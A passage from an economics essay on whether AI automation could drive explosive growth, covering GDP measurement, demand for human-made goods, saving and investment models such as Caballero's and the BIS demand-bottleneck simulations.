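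These are one researcher's judgments, and Trammell says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them. His examples show that new or scarce goods could hold GDP growth down, but they can't be used to estimate how likely that is. He also notes that some of these limits exist only because people are free to buy the scarce goods. If governments banned paid work and the renting of beaches and artifacts, GDP growth could explode again, though people would be worse off.

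### What to track instead

One alternative is to value all output at the prices of some fixed year. Wentworth suggests that today's output at 1960 prices gives a fair idea of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell rejects fixed prices because if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would be enormous, but nobody would think the economy had taken off.

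He doubts that any single measure can replace GDP, and suggests choosing one to fit the question. Energy use would show how fast civilization is using up the universe's resources. He tentatively accepts GDP growth as a guide to how quickly the world seems to be changing, if people pay attention to goods roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

To measure wellbeing, he and Jones use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the value is $10 million. This amount rises when life becomes more enjoyable, and also when an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to remove the second effect:

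growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a statistical life + ρ − i

where ρ is again the discount rate and i is now the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, which adds up to about a sevenfold rise. Standard calculations based on consumption give roughly a doubling.

The result is fragile. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the 2.3% average includes a decline of 0.5% a year after 1980. Trammell and Jones, quoted in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Pethokoukis 2026), also warn that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven.

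### Slow GDP growth and fast physical change

Forecasters often use GDP growth as a proxy for the pace of technology. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates 30% growth by imagining change at ten times its usual speed. At that speed, bringing electricity to British and American factories and homes, which took from about 1880 to 1950, would take seven years. This picture is reasonable if progress speeds up across most goods together, but technology could change just as fast without producing 30% growth.

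Suppose robot-made goods take 2% of spending and their output doubles every year, while everything else grows by 1%. Measured growth is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%, which is close to the recent rate. If the price of the robot-made goods halves each year, their share of spending stays at 2%. After ten years the economy makes 1,024 times as many of them, and might use far more energy, metal and land, but measured growth is still about 3%. Wentworth concludes that smooth GDP figures are almost no evidence of whether progress in AI will be smooth.

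Satiation can therefore slow measured growth in two ways. People might stop adding factories and robots because they have no use for more output, as the demand objection predicts. Or the economy might keep expanding physically while the goods whose output grows fastest make up a shrinking share of GDP. Measured growth could be 3% a year in either case, but only the second would need a thousand times as many machines.

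## Will people pay for human-made goods, and would that slow growth?

Measured growth slows when people shift their spending to things whose output grows slowly, and human labour is an obvious candidate. The number of robots could multiply many times over, but the number of workers can't exceed the population. If people tired of machine-made goods but still wanted other people's work, most spending could end up on that work, whose supply hardly grows.

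A human-made good is a good or service that people value partly because a person made or performed it. A chair counts if the buyer cares that a person built it, but not if a carpenter built it only because no machine could do the job as cheaply. In his Forethought essay, Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and mostly discusses performers such as musicians and athletes. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* about a "relational sector" that also includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality.

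The two groups differ greatly in size. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and the sector's wages are less than 0.6%. The jobs Imas counts employ nearly 50 million Americans. Many of them have these jobs because machines cannot yet do the work, so the figure does not show how many customers would insist on a human.

### What people say and what they pay

In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for AI-generated work, though they did not actually have to pay.

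People also rate work higher when they think a human made it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The effect persisted despite several attempts to weaken it. In an experiment in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people saw more creative value in a picture labelled as human-made when they compared it with pictures labelled as AI-made. A growing supply of AI art might therefore make human art look better, at least to people who are rating it rather than buying it.

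People who rate AI-made work lower do not always offer less for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the others believed it was Brown's. Participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Those who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a clear but modest gap. The two groups' offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, which chance could easily explain.

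About 37% of participants said they would pay more for a story by a human. Even among them, the AI label made almost no difference to the money or time they offered. But participants made these choices in private and halfway through a story. Some people might pay extra for human writing when others can see it, to show their support for writers, or might never open a story with an AI label.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market for computer games. Amateurs and creative professionals each improved very simple games by instructing an AI coding agent. An AI model also redesigned the same games on its own, from a single prompt and without testing the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play an improved game instead of the simple one, and a randomly drawn price decided whether they bought it. This method gives buyers no reason to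 misstate what a game is worth to them.

In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for those of human amateurs. They also offered less for professionals' games than for the AI's. If buyers cared whether a human had designed a game, the AI's lead should have shrunk when they found out. Across the studies, the lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know and 6.0 cents when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers who saw the labels recalled them correctly for 92.8% of games, so they had not simply ignored them. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

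The experiment is a fairly weak test of the preference for human-made goods, because an AI agent wrote the code for every game. Buyers may care less that a person gave the instructions for a game than that a person knitted a jumper. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that the results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books, and suggest that buyers who knew a designer might behave differently.

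Conlon and Schwardmann cite two earlier experimental studies as evidence that people usually value a product more when they can see the human effort behind it. Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer studied a "handmade effect" in 2015, and Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found in 2021 that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when they buy goods for symbolic reasons.

Music also gives a different result. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human ones. When they learned that a song was AI-generated, they were less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the label did not lower ratings. Pop listeners may care more about the singer, whereas a one-minute game has no author they know.

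A preference for human work can support spending on it only if buyers can tell which work is human-made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when everyone else judged the same pictures. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. Without labels that people trust, some of the money meant for human artists would be spent on AI-made work.

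### Paying for what others cannot have

Imas thinks people want things partly because other people want them and cannot get them, so his argument does not require human-made objects to look or work better than machine-made ones. Because this desire depends on comparison, rising living standards need not satisfy it.

Imas and Madarasz (2023), in *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested the idea in four experiments with real purchases. In the first, which had 118 participants, people bid for a custom T-shirt. In some sessions the experimenter rolled a die to bar some of the group from bidding. The median bid from the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid. There were enough shirts for everyone, so the bidders were not competing with each other.

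Another experiment used an art print and 446 online participants, each in a group of four. Participants who knew that the other three wanted the print at least as much as they did offered 68 cents more, on a base of $3.67, when all three might lose the chance to buy it than when only one might. Those who knew that the others wanted it less did not raise their offers. In the final experiment, median offers rose from $4 to $6 when 40% of participants were to be excluded. That is a 50% increase, although Imas's essay describes the increase in that kind of test as nearly a doubling. About a fifth of participants offered less when others were excluded.

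These experiments show that people pay more for exclusivity, but not that human work has more of it. An experiment by Graelin Mandel and Imas, which Imas describes in his essay, links exclusivity to human work. People bid for physical art prints that the researchers described as involving AI to different degrees. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas suggests that people see anything an AI made as something it could make again.

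Human work has a modest advantage. If both prints were worth $10 in a large edition, the only copy of the human-made print would be worth $14.40 and the only copy of the AI-made print $12.10, a gap of 19%. The 44% and 21% premiums for being the only copy do not show which print people would value more if there were many copies of each.

Exclusivity would do little for growth, however much people paid for it. If buyers offer twice as much for the same number of prints, statisticians record higher prices and no extra output. Rich people could spend ever more on exclusive things without raising real consumption.

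### What richer households buy

Spending surveys cover many more goods than the experiments do. In 2022, the highest-income fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The ratio was higher for eating out, entertainment and education, three categories that Imas counts as having a strong human element.

In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, the economist Joachim Hubmer found the same pattern in data on all consumer spending. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. As a country gets richer, its spending should therefore shift toward such goods and raise labour's share of income. But labour's share has fallen in the United States in recent decades, because technology made production more capital-intensive and this outweighed the effect of the shift in spending.

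People may buy labour-intensive goods without caring whether a human does the work. A household may pay for nursing or a haircut because no machine does the job well. Hubmer's evidence shows that richer people buy more human labour at today's prices and with today's machines, but it can't show whether they would still do so if a robot were just as good.

Starbucks has tested this more directly. Imas describes how the coffee chain used more machines and fewer staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. The seats and ceramic cups are not labour, so the case doesn't show how much customers value the barista.

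In other cases, buyers have chosen the machine. Trammell notes that many people prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a human driver. People also spend much more in total on films than on live theatre. But they spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, although computers play far better. Viewers care about the result because people are competing.

Vollrath's guess about Jeff Bezos's hand-spun suits also implies that the rich value human work. If more people became that rich and had similar tastes, work that machines took over long ago could return. Weaving, tailoring and cooking by hand could employ many more people than they do now.

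Some people might return to such work because they enjoy it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, designers were willing to pay an average of 41 cents to design a game rather than skip the task, although that included the value of the money they hoped to earn from it. And 71.5% were willing to pay for a personal link to their finished game. When people make things for their own pleasure, GDP includes only what they spend on materials and tools.

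### How a mild preference can take over spending

Trammell uses a simple formula to show that human-made goods could dominate spending even if people cared little about them. A person's wellbeing is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and human-made goods only 1. People could live well with no human-made goods at all.

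Prices are again proportional to marginal utility, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human-made ones. The share of spending that goes to human-made goods is therefore

Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of workers per person is fixed, while K starts at 1 and grows by 30% a year. The table shows how spending and growth in real consumption change.

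| Machine-made goods (K) | Years of 30% growth | Share of wellbeing from human-made goods | Share of spending on human-made goods | Growth in measured consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 4 | 6% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 6 | 6% | 52% | 14% |
| 8 | 8 | 6% | 93% | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 6% | 99% | 0.4% |

Human-made goods eventually take nearly all spending, although they never provide more than a tenth of wellbeing. People have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, so they bid up the price of human-made goods, which are the only thing still scarce. Measured consumption never exceeds about 4.2 times its starting level, however many goods the machines produce.

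If nobody wanted human-made goods, people would spend all their money on machine-made ones, and measured consumption would grow by 30% a year for as long as K did, but people would gain almost nothing from that growth after K reached 5. In this example, satiation happens with or without a taste for human-made goods. The taste gives satiated people something else to spend on, which makes the satiation visible in the GDP figures.

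How soon this happens depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. In Trammell's formula they tire very fast. Suppose instead that people's wellbeing is 10K/(1 + K) from machine-made goods and L/(1 + L) from human-made ones, the type of formula Trammell uses for food and string quartets. The ceilings are still 10 and 1. Human-made goods then take half of spending after 14 years instead of six, and measured consumption is still growing by 23% a year after nine years. Trammell shows that human-made goods eventually take nearly all spending whenever the wellbeing from machine-made goods has an upper limit, but they may not if there is no limit.

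In the same example, human-made goods are a luxury. Suppose the economy has 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 unit of human-made goods per person. At the resulting prices, someone with half the average budget spends 20% of it on human-made goods, someone with an average budget spends 52%, and someone with ten times the average spends 81%. Hubmer found a similar pattern in household data. But the person with ten times the average budget buys nearly 16 units of human-made goods, and the economy has only one unit per person. If everyone became ten times richer, they would push up the price of human work without getting more of it.

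### Slower growth and a larger share for workers

Slower growth and a high share of income for workers can occur separately. If human-made goods take a steady share of spending and their output does not grow, then

consumption growth = (1 − share) × growth of machine-made goods

If machine-made goods grow at 30% a year, consumption grows at 27% when human-made goods take 10% of spending, and at 22.5% when they take 25%. Human-made goods would need to take 90% of spending to bring growth down to 3%. If output of machine-made goods doubled every year, consumption would grow by 40% a year even with human-made goods taking 60% of spending.

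People might instead move their spending to beachfront land, which would hold back measured growth as much as spending on singers would, but the money would go to landowners rather than to workers. Trammell also expects wages to rise in absolute terms in most models of this kind, even if workers' share of income falls toward zero, so workers could become much richer while the owners of machines became even richer.

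Total output also includes investment goods, which don't need to be made by humans. Buyers may care who performs a song, but few will care who built the factory machines that made the recording equipment. Trammell therefore suggests separate formulas for consumption and capital. In his version, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − δ, as in the A-times-K model, even if consumption barely grows. A preference for human-made goods can slow growth in consumption without slowing growth in the capital stock, provided that people still want to save.

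### Trammell's reasons to doubt a lasting effect

Despite his own example, Trammell thinks human-made goods will probably slow the long-run decline in workers' share of income but not reverse it. One reason is that the other scarce goods he lists, such as natural resources and products that only one firm may sell, would compete for the same spending. Mining already makes up 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than arts, entertainment and recreation. This competition would be bad for wages, but it wouldn't make growth any faster.

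His argument about time does remove some of the drag. Most human-made goods of the future would take up the buyer's time, since the buyer has to spend time with the performer or the work to get anything from the human touch. As in Becker's model, the main cost of a concert may then be the evening it takes. Trammell adds human-made goods to his formula for time spent with machine-made ones:

(1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

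Here L is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-made goods, and N is again the quality of machine-made goods. Spending all one's time on human-made goods is worth 1, and spending it all on machine-made goods is worth N(1 − e^−K).

If K is 5, the part in brackets is about 0.99. If N is 0.8, time with machines is worth 0.79, and people do best by spending all their time on human-made goods. If N rises to 3, it is worth 2.98, and people would turn down human-made goods even if they were free. Trammell compares this to horses, which few people would go back to riding for transport even if it were free. Real people would probably want a mixture, because each extra hour spent on anything is worth less to them, but the formula leaves this out.

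The argument also applies to appetite and to space at home. A meal cooked by a human takes the place of a robot-made meal that might be tastier and healthier, and a handmade chair takes up room that a more comfortable one could fill. People could avoid this problem by buying machine-made goods with a tiny human contribution, such as a single stitch or a pinch of salt, but Trammell doubts that this would satisfy a real wish for human work. If people did give up human-made goods, growth would again depend on how fast N improved.

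New goods are his other reason. If inventions raise the ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer, the formula becomes

N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

with N now standing for the range of goods. Suppose K is 100 and L is 1. If N is 10, human-made goods take 99% of spending. If N has grown to 100 along with K, they take 1%, and consumption grows almost as fast as machine output does. The same preference for human work can lead to either result, depending on how fast inventors find new uses for machines.

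Trammell uses history to argue that inventors will keep up. The supply of soda per American has grown many times over in the past century, while the Coca-Cola Company could restrict the supply of its original drink to the most profitable amount. Its share of soda sales still fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% now, because other firms invented new drinks. In another of his examples, economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would get tired of horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their money on singing.

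The comparison with Coke is imperfect, because buyers might see a person and a robot as different in a way that two drinks are not. Trammell grants that even a quintillion-dollar effort might fail to produce entertainment that people prefer to watching the footballer Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But he thinks a human identity alone is probably weak protection, since every product has its own identity.

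He also doubts that the desire for status will protect human-made goods. Rich people can show off by hiring large staffs, but also by owning sports teams, newspapers or rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune. If wealth gradually passes to people who compete by investing, more money will go to capital and less to human labour. Status-seeking could then speed up growth, because the winners would keep building machines.

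### Imas's narrower claim

Imas argues that in rich countries, spending and jobs will move from goods that AI makes cheap to services where a person is part of what the customer is buying. He expects these services to remain a substantial part of the economy, but he does not claim that labour's share of income has to rise or even stay the same. He is less confident about poorer countries that depend on making cheap goods for rich ones.

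Imas reads the history of craftwork differently from Trammell. Factories replaced most weavers and cobblers because people on tight budgets wanted cheap shirts and shoes, which does not show what people will want once such goods cost almost nothing. He points to the very rich, who can already afford any machine-made good and still buy handmade clothes, original art and hand-prepared food.

Trammell replied in the comments under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human work in every period. Yet people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors have given them other things to buy. He argued that billionaires' spending today may be as poor a guide to the future as the spending of a medieval English lord with 40 times the average income would have been to the budget of an American on $40,000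 today.

Imas answered that medieval lords could not choose between craftwork and good automated substitutes, whereas rich people today can. He also thought performers were too narrow an example, because when machines take over the routine parts of a teacher's or nurse's job, the personal part will remain and become the main thing people pay for. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee are partly human-made goods in this sense, spending on such goods may have risen over time and could keep rising. He still thought the rich might favour human work only because nobody has yet invented the machine-made goods they would switch to.

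I think Trammell has the better argument about the choices of today's rich. A rich family that hires a private tutor or chef is not turning down a robot that teaches or cooks just as well, because no such robot is on sale. When buyers of games had a machine-made alternative that was at least as good, most of the preference for human-made goods that people report in surveys disappeared. But games, stories and songs are a poor guide to care and teaching, where the customer has a relationship with the worker. Care and teaching make up much of the sector Imas describes, so his claim could hold even if people are happy with machine-made entertainment.

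Even if Imas is right, the effect on growth would be limited unless human-made goods took up a very large share of spending. If they made up a quarter of spending, machine output would have to grow by 40% a year, rather than 30%, for consumption to grow at the explosive rate of 30%.

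## Can investment keep output growing while human consumption stands still?

GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so it could keep growing after people stopped buying more for themselves, as long as firms bought more machines each year. This could go on indefinitely, but only if somebody had a reason to want the machines.

### The arithmetic at constant prices

Suppose investment starts at 20% of GDP and grows by 50% a year, while consumption does not grow. GDP growth in any year is then investment's share of GDP multiplied by 50%.

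| Year | Investment | Consumption | GDP | Investment share | GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 110 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 68 | 80 | 148 | 46% | 23% |
| 5 | 152 | 80 | 232 | 65% | 33% |
| 10 | 1,153 | 80 | 1,233 | 94% | 47% |

Growth passes the explosive threshold of 30% after five years, and people never consume more than they did at the start.

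The table holds prices constant. If machines became a third cheaper each year relative to consumer goods, firms could buy 50% more of them each year without spending more. Investment's share would stay at 20%, and chain-weighted GDP would grow by only 10% a year, even though the number of machines rose just as fast as in the table.

Investment can also grow only as fast as machines can produce more machines. In the A-times-K economy, where output is proportional to capital, fixed consumption C leaves capital growing at

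A − δ − C/K

If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year (A) and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ), capital of 250 produces output of 100. With consumption fixed at 80, 20 is left for investment. Replacing worn-out capital takes 12.5 of that, so capital grows by 3%. As capital and output grow, consumption takes a smaller share of output, which leaves a larger share for investment. Annual growth reaches 26% after ten years and approaches 35% (A − δ). Sustained growth of 50% would require an A of at least 0.55.

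### Machines that build machines

Economists argued about this possibility more than a century ago. Karl Marx had divided the economy into two groups of industries, one making machines and materials and the other making consumer goods. From the 1890s, the Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky used this division to argue that firms could always sell their output if the industries grew in the right proportions, even while consumption shrank. For example, iron goes into machines, machines dig coal, and coal smelts more iron. In a book published in 1905, he imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one. That worker would run all the machinery to produce new machines and whatever the capitalists wanted to consume, and capital would keep growing as before.

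Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German socialist, argued in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that investment alone could not sustain growth. She accepted that the arithmetic could work, but could not see why capitalists would build machines merely to build more machines. They invest because they expect to sell the product at a profit, and she thought the buyers had to come from outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and people in the colonies. In her view, once capitalism had absorbed these buyers, it could no longer grow.

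Nikolai Bukharin, a Soviet economist and politician, replied to Luxemburg in the 1920s that capitalists who invest are themselves buyers. He was right that if they want to buy all the output that nobody consumes, none is left unsold and they don't need customers in the colonies. Luxemburg's question of why they would want to is still a good one, and neither Tugan-Baranovsky's proportions nor Bukharin's reply answers it.

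John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, published in German in 1937, gives consumer demand no separate role. Each production process turns one bundle of goods into another, workers' food is an input like coal, and people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. Suppose producing 100 machines uses up 50 machines in the factories and 20 on the farms that feed the workers. The economy turns 70 machines into 100, so it grows by 43% each period. If robots replace the workers, the farms are no longer needed, so 50 machines produce 100 and the economy doubles each period.

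Consumption slows growth in this model because it uses output that could be reinvested. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum steady growth rate, and that the interest rate equals it. In the A-times-K economy, that rate is A − δ. The result shows how fast an economy could grow if its owners reinvested everything, but the model assumes that they do.

### The saver's rule

To see when owners would choose to reinvest, suppose someone in a fully automated economy gives up $1 of consumption and buys capital. A year later they have 1 + A − δ dollars. Two things reduce the value of this gain to them. They discount wellbeing by ρ for each year they have to wait. They will also be consuming more by then, and if consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar loses about ηg of its value, where η is again how fast marginal utility falls. They save up to the point where the gain only just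 covers the two losses:

A − δ = ρ + ηg

Rearranging gives the standard formula for consumption growth, with A − δ as the return on capital:

g = (A − δ − ρ) / η

The table uses the same A of 0.4 and δ of 5%, and an impatience of 2%. Capital therefore returns 35%. The share of output that people invest is (g + δ)/A.

| η | Growth in output and consumption | Share of output invested | Consumption out of an initial output of 100 |
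|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 54% | 46 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 21% | 79 |

At this return on capital, savers choose explosive growth only if η is below 1.1. If η is 10, meaning that the value of extra consumption falls very quickly, savers invest about the same share as people do now. The economy then grows at about today's rate, although its machines could support growth ten times as fast.

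Consumption grows as fast as output in every row. These savers are postponing consumption, so investment replaces it only for a while. If people with an η of 1 now consume 75 out of 100, they cut their consumption to 5, and it takes about eight years to return to 75, while output grows about 15-fold. So even ordinary savers could in principle produce several years of explosive growth while consuming less than they do today, but only because they expected to consume far more afterwards. Hardly anyone would accept a 93% cut in living standards for that. With an η of 2, consumption falls from 75 to 46 and recovers in about three years.

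### Savers with a bliss point

A bliss point removes the reason to postpone. Once people own enough capital to supply that level of consumption for ever, another machine does nothing for them. In the A-times-K economy they need

K = C* / (A − δ)

where C* is the bliss point. If C* is $1 million a year per person, that takes about $2.9 million of capital, which produces $1.14 million of output. The remaining $140,000 replaces what wears out. Output stops there, at about 50 times Gaggl's figure for average world output per person.

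Saint-Paul considers a case where extra machines add less and less to output. As an illustration, let output be the square root of capital, let a tenth of capital wear out each year, and let people be satiated when they consume 1.6. Four units of capital are enough, because they produce 2 and 0.4 goes on replacement. With four units, an extra unit of capital returns 15% a year after wear. People who discount the future by less than 15% a year save until they have four units and then stop adding capital. Less patient people stop earlier and never reach satiation.

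If the economy starts with more than four units of capital, people consume 1.6 from the beginning and the rest of the output goes into machines. Capital rises to 64, where output is 8 and 6.4 of it only replaces machines that wear out. Output is then four times as high as with four units of capital, while consumption is the same. Economists would normally call this wasteful, because people could consume more if they kept less capital, but Saint-Paul points out that satiated people have no reason to want that.

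If output were proportional to capital, there would be no upper limit like the 64. Satiated people who reinvested everything they didn't use would see output grow at nearly A − δ for ever. This growth would make them no better off and, in the model, no worse off. It happens only because unused output in the model can only be reinvested. Real owners could hold less capital, as Vollrath suggested, by switching machines off or letting them rust. They would have a reason to do so if running the machines took any effort or spoiled any land.

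Investment can therefore keep growing while consumption stands still only if owners want capital for something other than their own consumption in the near future. They might want wealth for its own sake, for the power it gives them, or for a later use, such as supporting descendants or buying goods that nobody has invented yet.

### Owners who value wealth itself

Carroll's explanation for the saving of the richest households was that they value wealth itself. Economists represent this by adding wealth to the formula for wellbeing, for example

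u(c) + θ log W

where c is consumption, W is wealth and θ is the strength of the wish for wealth.

If an owner with this formula reinvests almost everything, an extra dollar left invested grows along with the rest of the fortune, so it adds the same amount, θ/W, to wellbeing every year. Discounted at the owner's rate of impatience, ρ, these yearly gains are worth θ/(ρW) in total. The owner consumes until another dollar of consumption is worth the same as another dollar saved.

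If η is 10, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar of consumption by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, while doubling wealth only halves the value of another dollar of wealth. The owner's fortune therefore has to grow 1,024-fold before they double their consumption. They reinvest nearly everything, so their wealth grows at close to 35% a year and their consumption at about 3.5%. If they didn't value wealth for its own sake, the whole economy would grow at only 3.3%.

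This works only if people tire of wealth more slowly than they tire of consumption. If the value of an extra dollar of either falls equally fast, consumption keeps pace with wealth. Straub's estimate that spending rises by 0.7% when lasting income rises by 1% gives an idea of the gap. If a wish for wealth fully explained that estimate, consumption would grow by about 24% a year while wealth grew by 35%. Consumption's share of output would halve about every seven years, but consumption itself would not stand still.

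A whole society might not save a larger share of its income as it gets richer, since the American saving rate did not rise with incomes over the twentieth century. But if the rich save mainly to stay ahead of others, people could still build a great many machines, because each person would have to save to keep up with the rest.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a race in which households that expect transformative AI compete for future control of AI labour. Each household's share depends on its wealth, so households accept a lower return on productive capital than they otherwise would. Interest rates could rise well before any technological breakthrough, because people who expect one are reluctant to lend money that they could use to secure a larger share. Satiation in food or holidays would not weaken this motive, because these households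 want control over what machines do.

### Caballero's saving glut

The MIT economist Ricardo Caballero put the wish for wealth into a model of AI investment. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), workers spend their wages and own nothing, while capitalists own all the capital and get wellbeing of log c + θW. In the long run, the return that capitalists require and the amount they consume both depend on their wealth:

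required return = ρ / (1 + θW)

consumption = ρW / (1 + θW)

With a ρ of 4% and a θ of 0.01, capitalists with wealth of 100 require a return of 2% and consume 2. With wealth of 900, they require 0.4% and consume 3.6. However rich they become, they never consume more than 4. Their saving makes capital cheap, as Mian and colleagues' "saving glut of the rich" does.

AI adds to the glut by moving income from workers to capitalists. In Caballero's model, capital can be ordinary machines or AI that does workers' tasks. Normally each extra machine earns less than the last, because there are no more workers to run it. Once AI is profitable to use, firms add AI labour and ordinary machines together, so the return on capital stops falling. It falls again when firms reach a limit on how much AI they can use, which depends on data, power and how quickly organisations can adapt.

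The economy can then settle at a low or a high level of capital. Suppose 5% of capital wears out each year and capital earns 6.5% while AI use is expanding, ignoring installation costs. Capitalists with wealth of 100 need 7% to cover the wear and their required return, so they won't hold the extra capital. Those with wealth of 300 need only 6%, so they want more. Above a wealth of about 167, capital grows until AI use reaches its limit and the return drops to what capitalists require.

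Rational investors who start at the low level stay there, because extra capital would pay less than the return they require at that level of wealth. Caballero argues that a period of excessive optimism could carry the economy across the dividing line. Investors overestimate the return, share prices rise, and firms build more. If investors discover their mistake before the economy crosses the line, it returns to where it began, but if they discover it afterwards, share prices fall and the capital stays.

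Workers earn higher wages at the high level because they have more ordinary machines to work with. But if workers start with two-thirds of output and AI makes labour four times as plentiful, their share falls to a sixth.

Capital stops growing at the high level too, and investment only replaces what wears out. Caballero's model therefore explains a large one-time rise in output, which ends when AI use reaches its limit. Without that limit, and with the return staying at 6.5%, his formula would produce the economy that Tugan-Baranovsky described. Capitalists with wealth above 167 would consume 2.5 a year however rich they became, and reinvest the rest forever. In this example, however, their wealth would grow by at most 1.5% a year, which is the 6.5% return less the 5% of capital that wears out. The formula does not work at a return of 35%, because the wellbeing from a saved dollar would then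 be infinite and capitalists would put off all consumption.

Some evidence suggests that abundant saving makes capital cheap. The natural rate of interest balances the supply of capital with the demand for it. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, finds that changes in demand and especially in supply lowered this rate by about 5 percentage points in advanced economies over about half a century. Growth in those economies slowed over the same period, so cheap capital alone did not start an investment boom; firms also needed profitable projects.

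### When inventors need consumers

A model from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion from Caballero's. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from October, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of investment in output and shrink the market for consumer goods. AI innovation might then no longer earn enough to continue.

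BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes simulations from Rungcharoenkitkul's work in which AI capital can take over a rising share of tasks, and workers and capital owners spend different shares of an extra dollar. A firm in the simulations pays to invent something and automate another task only if it expects the profits to cover the cost. As automation moves income from workers to owners, more money goes into AI and less into consumer goods. Firms that foresee a smaller market do not automate the next task, so productivity stalls even though the technology could do more.

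The simulations have four outcomes:

- Business as usual, where labour is still the limiting input. Output grows by 2% a year and the natural rate of interest stays where it was before AI.
- A bounded productivity boost, where growth is permanently higher by a constant amount. The natural rate rises.
- Transformative AI, where AI improves itself and growth keeps accelerating. Labour's share of income falls toward zero and the natural rate rises.
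- A demand bottleneck, where growth rises at first and later drops below its old trend as automation stalls. The natural rate also rises and then falls below its starting point.

Labour's share falls less in the demand bottleneck than under transformative AI, because automation stops partway, but it falls more than in the other two cases.

BIS bases trend productivity, profit margins and how long inventions stay profitable on standard estimates. It then varies how much AI can automate and how far innovation relies on consumer demand, and these choices determine which outcome occurs. The simulations therefore show that a demand bottleneck is possible, but not how likely it is. BIS says the effect on interest rates depends on things nobody knows yet, including how much AI profits rely on consumers, how fast competition erodes those profits, and how soon AI products become obsolete. The growth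 chart runs to 2060 on a scale that ends at 5% a year, so the simulations are far from an economy growing at 30%.

I think the result depends mostly on who buys the inventions. Suppose a firm's technique is used in 1% of all consumer goods, and the firm earns a fifth of those goods' value as profit. When output is 100 and consumption is 75, its profit is 0.15 a year. If investment's share of output rises from 25% to 65%, consumption falls to 35 and profit falls to 0.07. Profit returns to 0.15 once output reaches 214, which would take about three years at 30% growth. Such inventors lose out only if investment's share rises too fast for output growth to make up for it, or if total consumption stays flat.

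Even when consumption is flat, firms can sell some inventions to other firms. The reward for a technique that makes robots cheaper, for example, grows as the economy invests in more robots. If most innovation were of this kind, the bottleneck would not appear as long as owners wanted more capital. In the model, firms stop because they look ahead to final customers, as Luxemburg thought capitalists would. Tugan-Baranovsky would have answered that firms that build machines are customers too.

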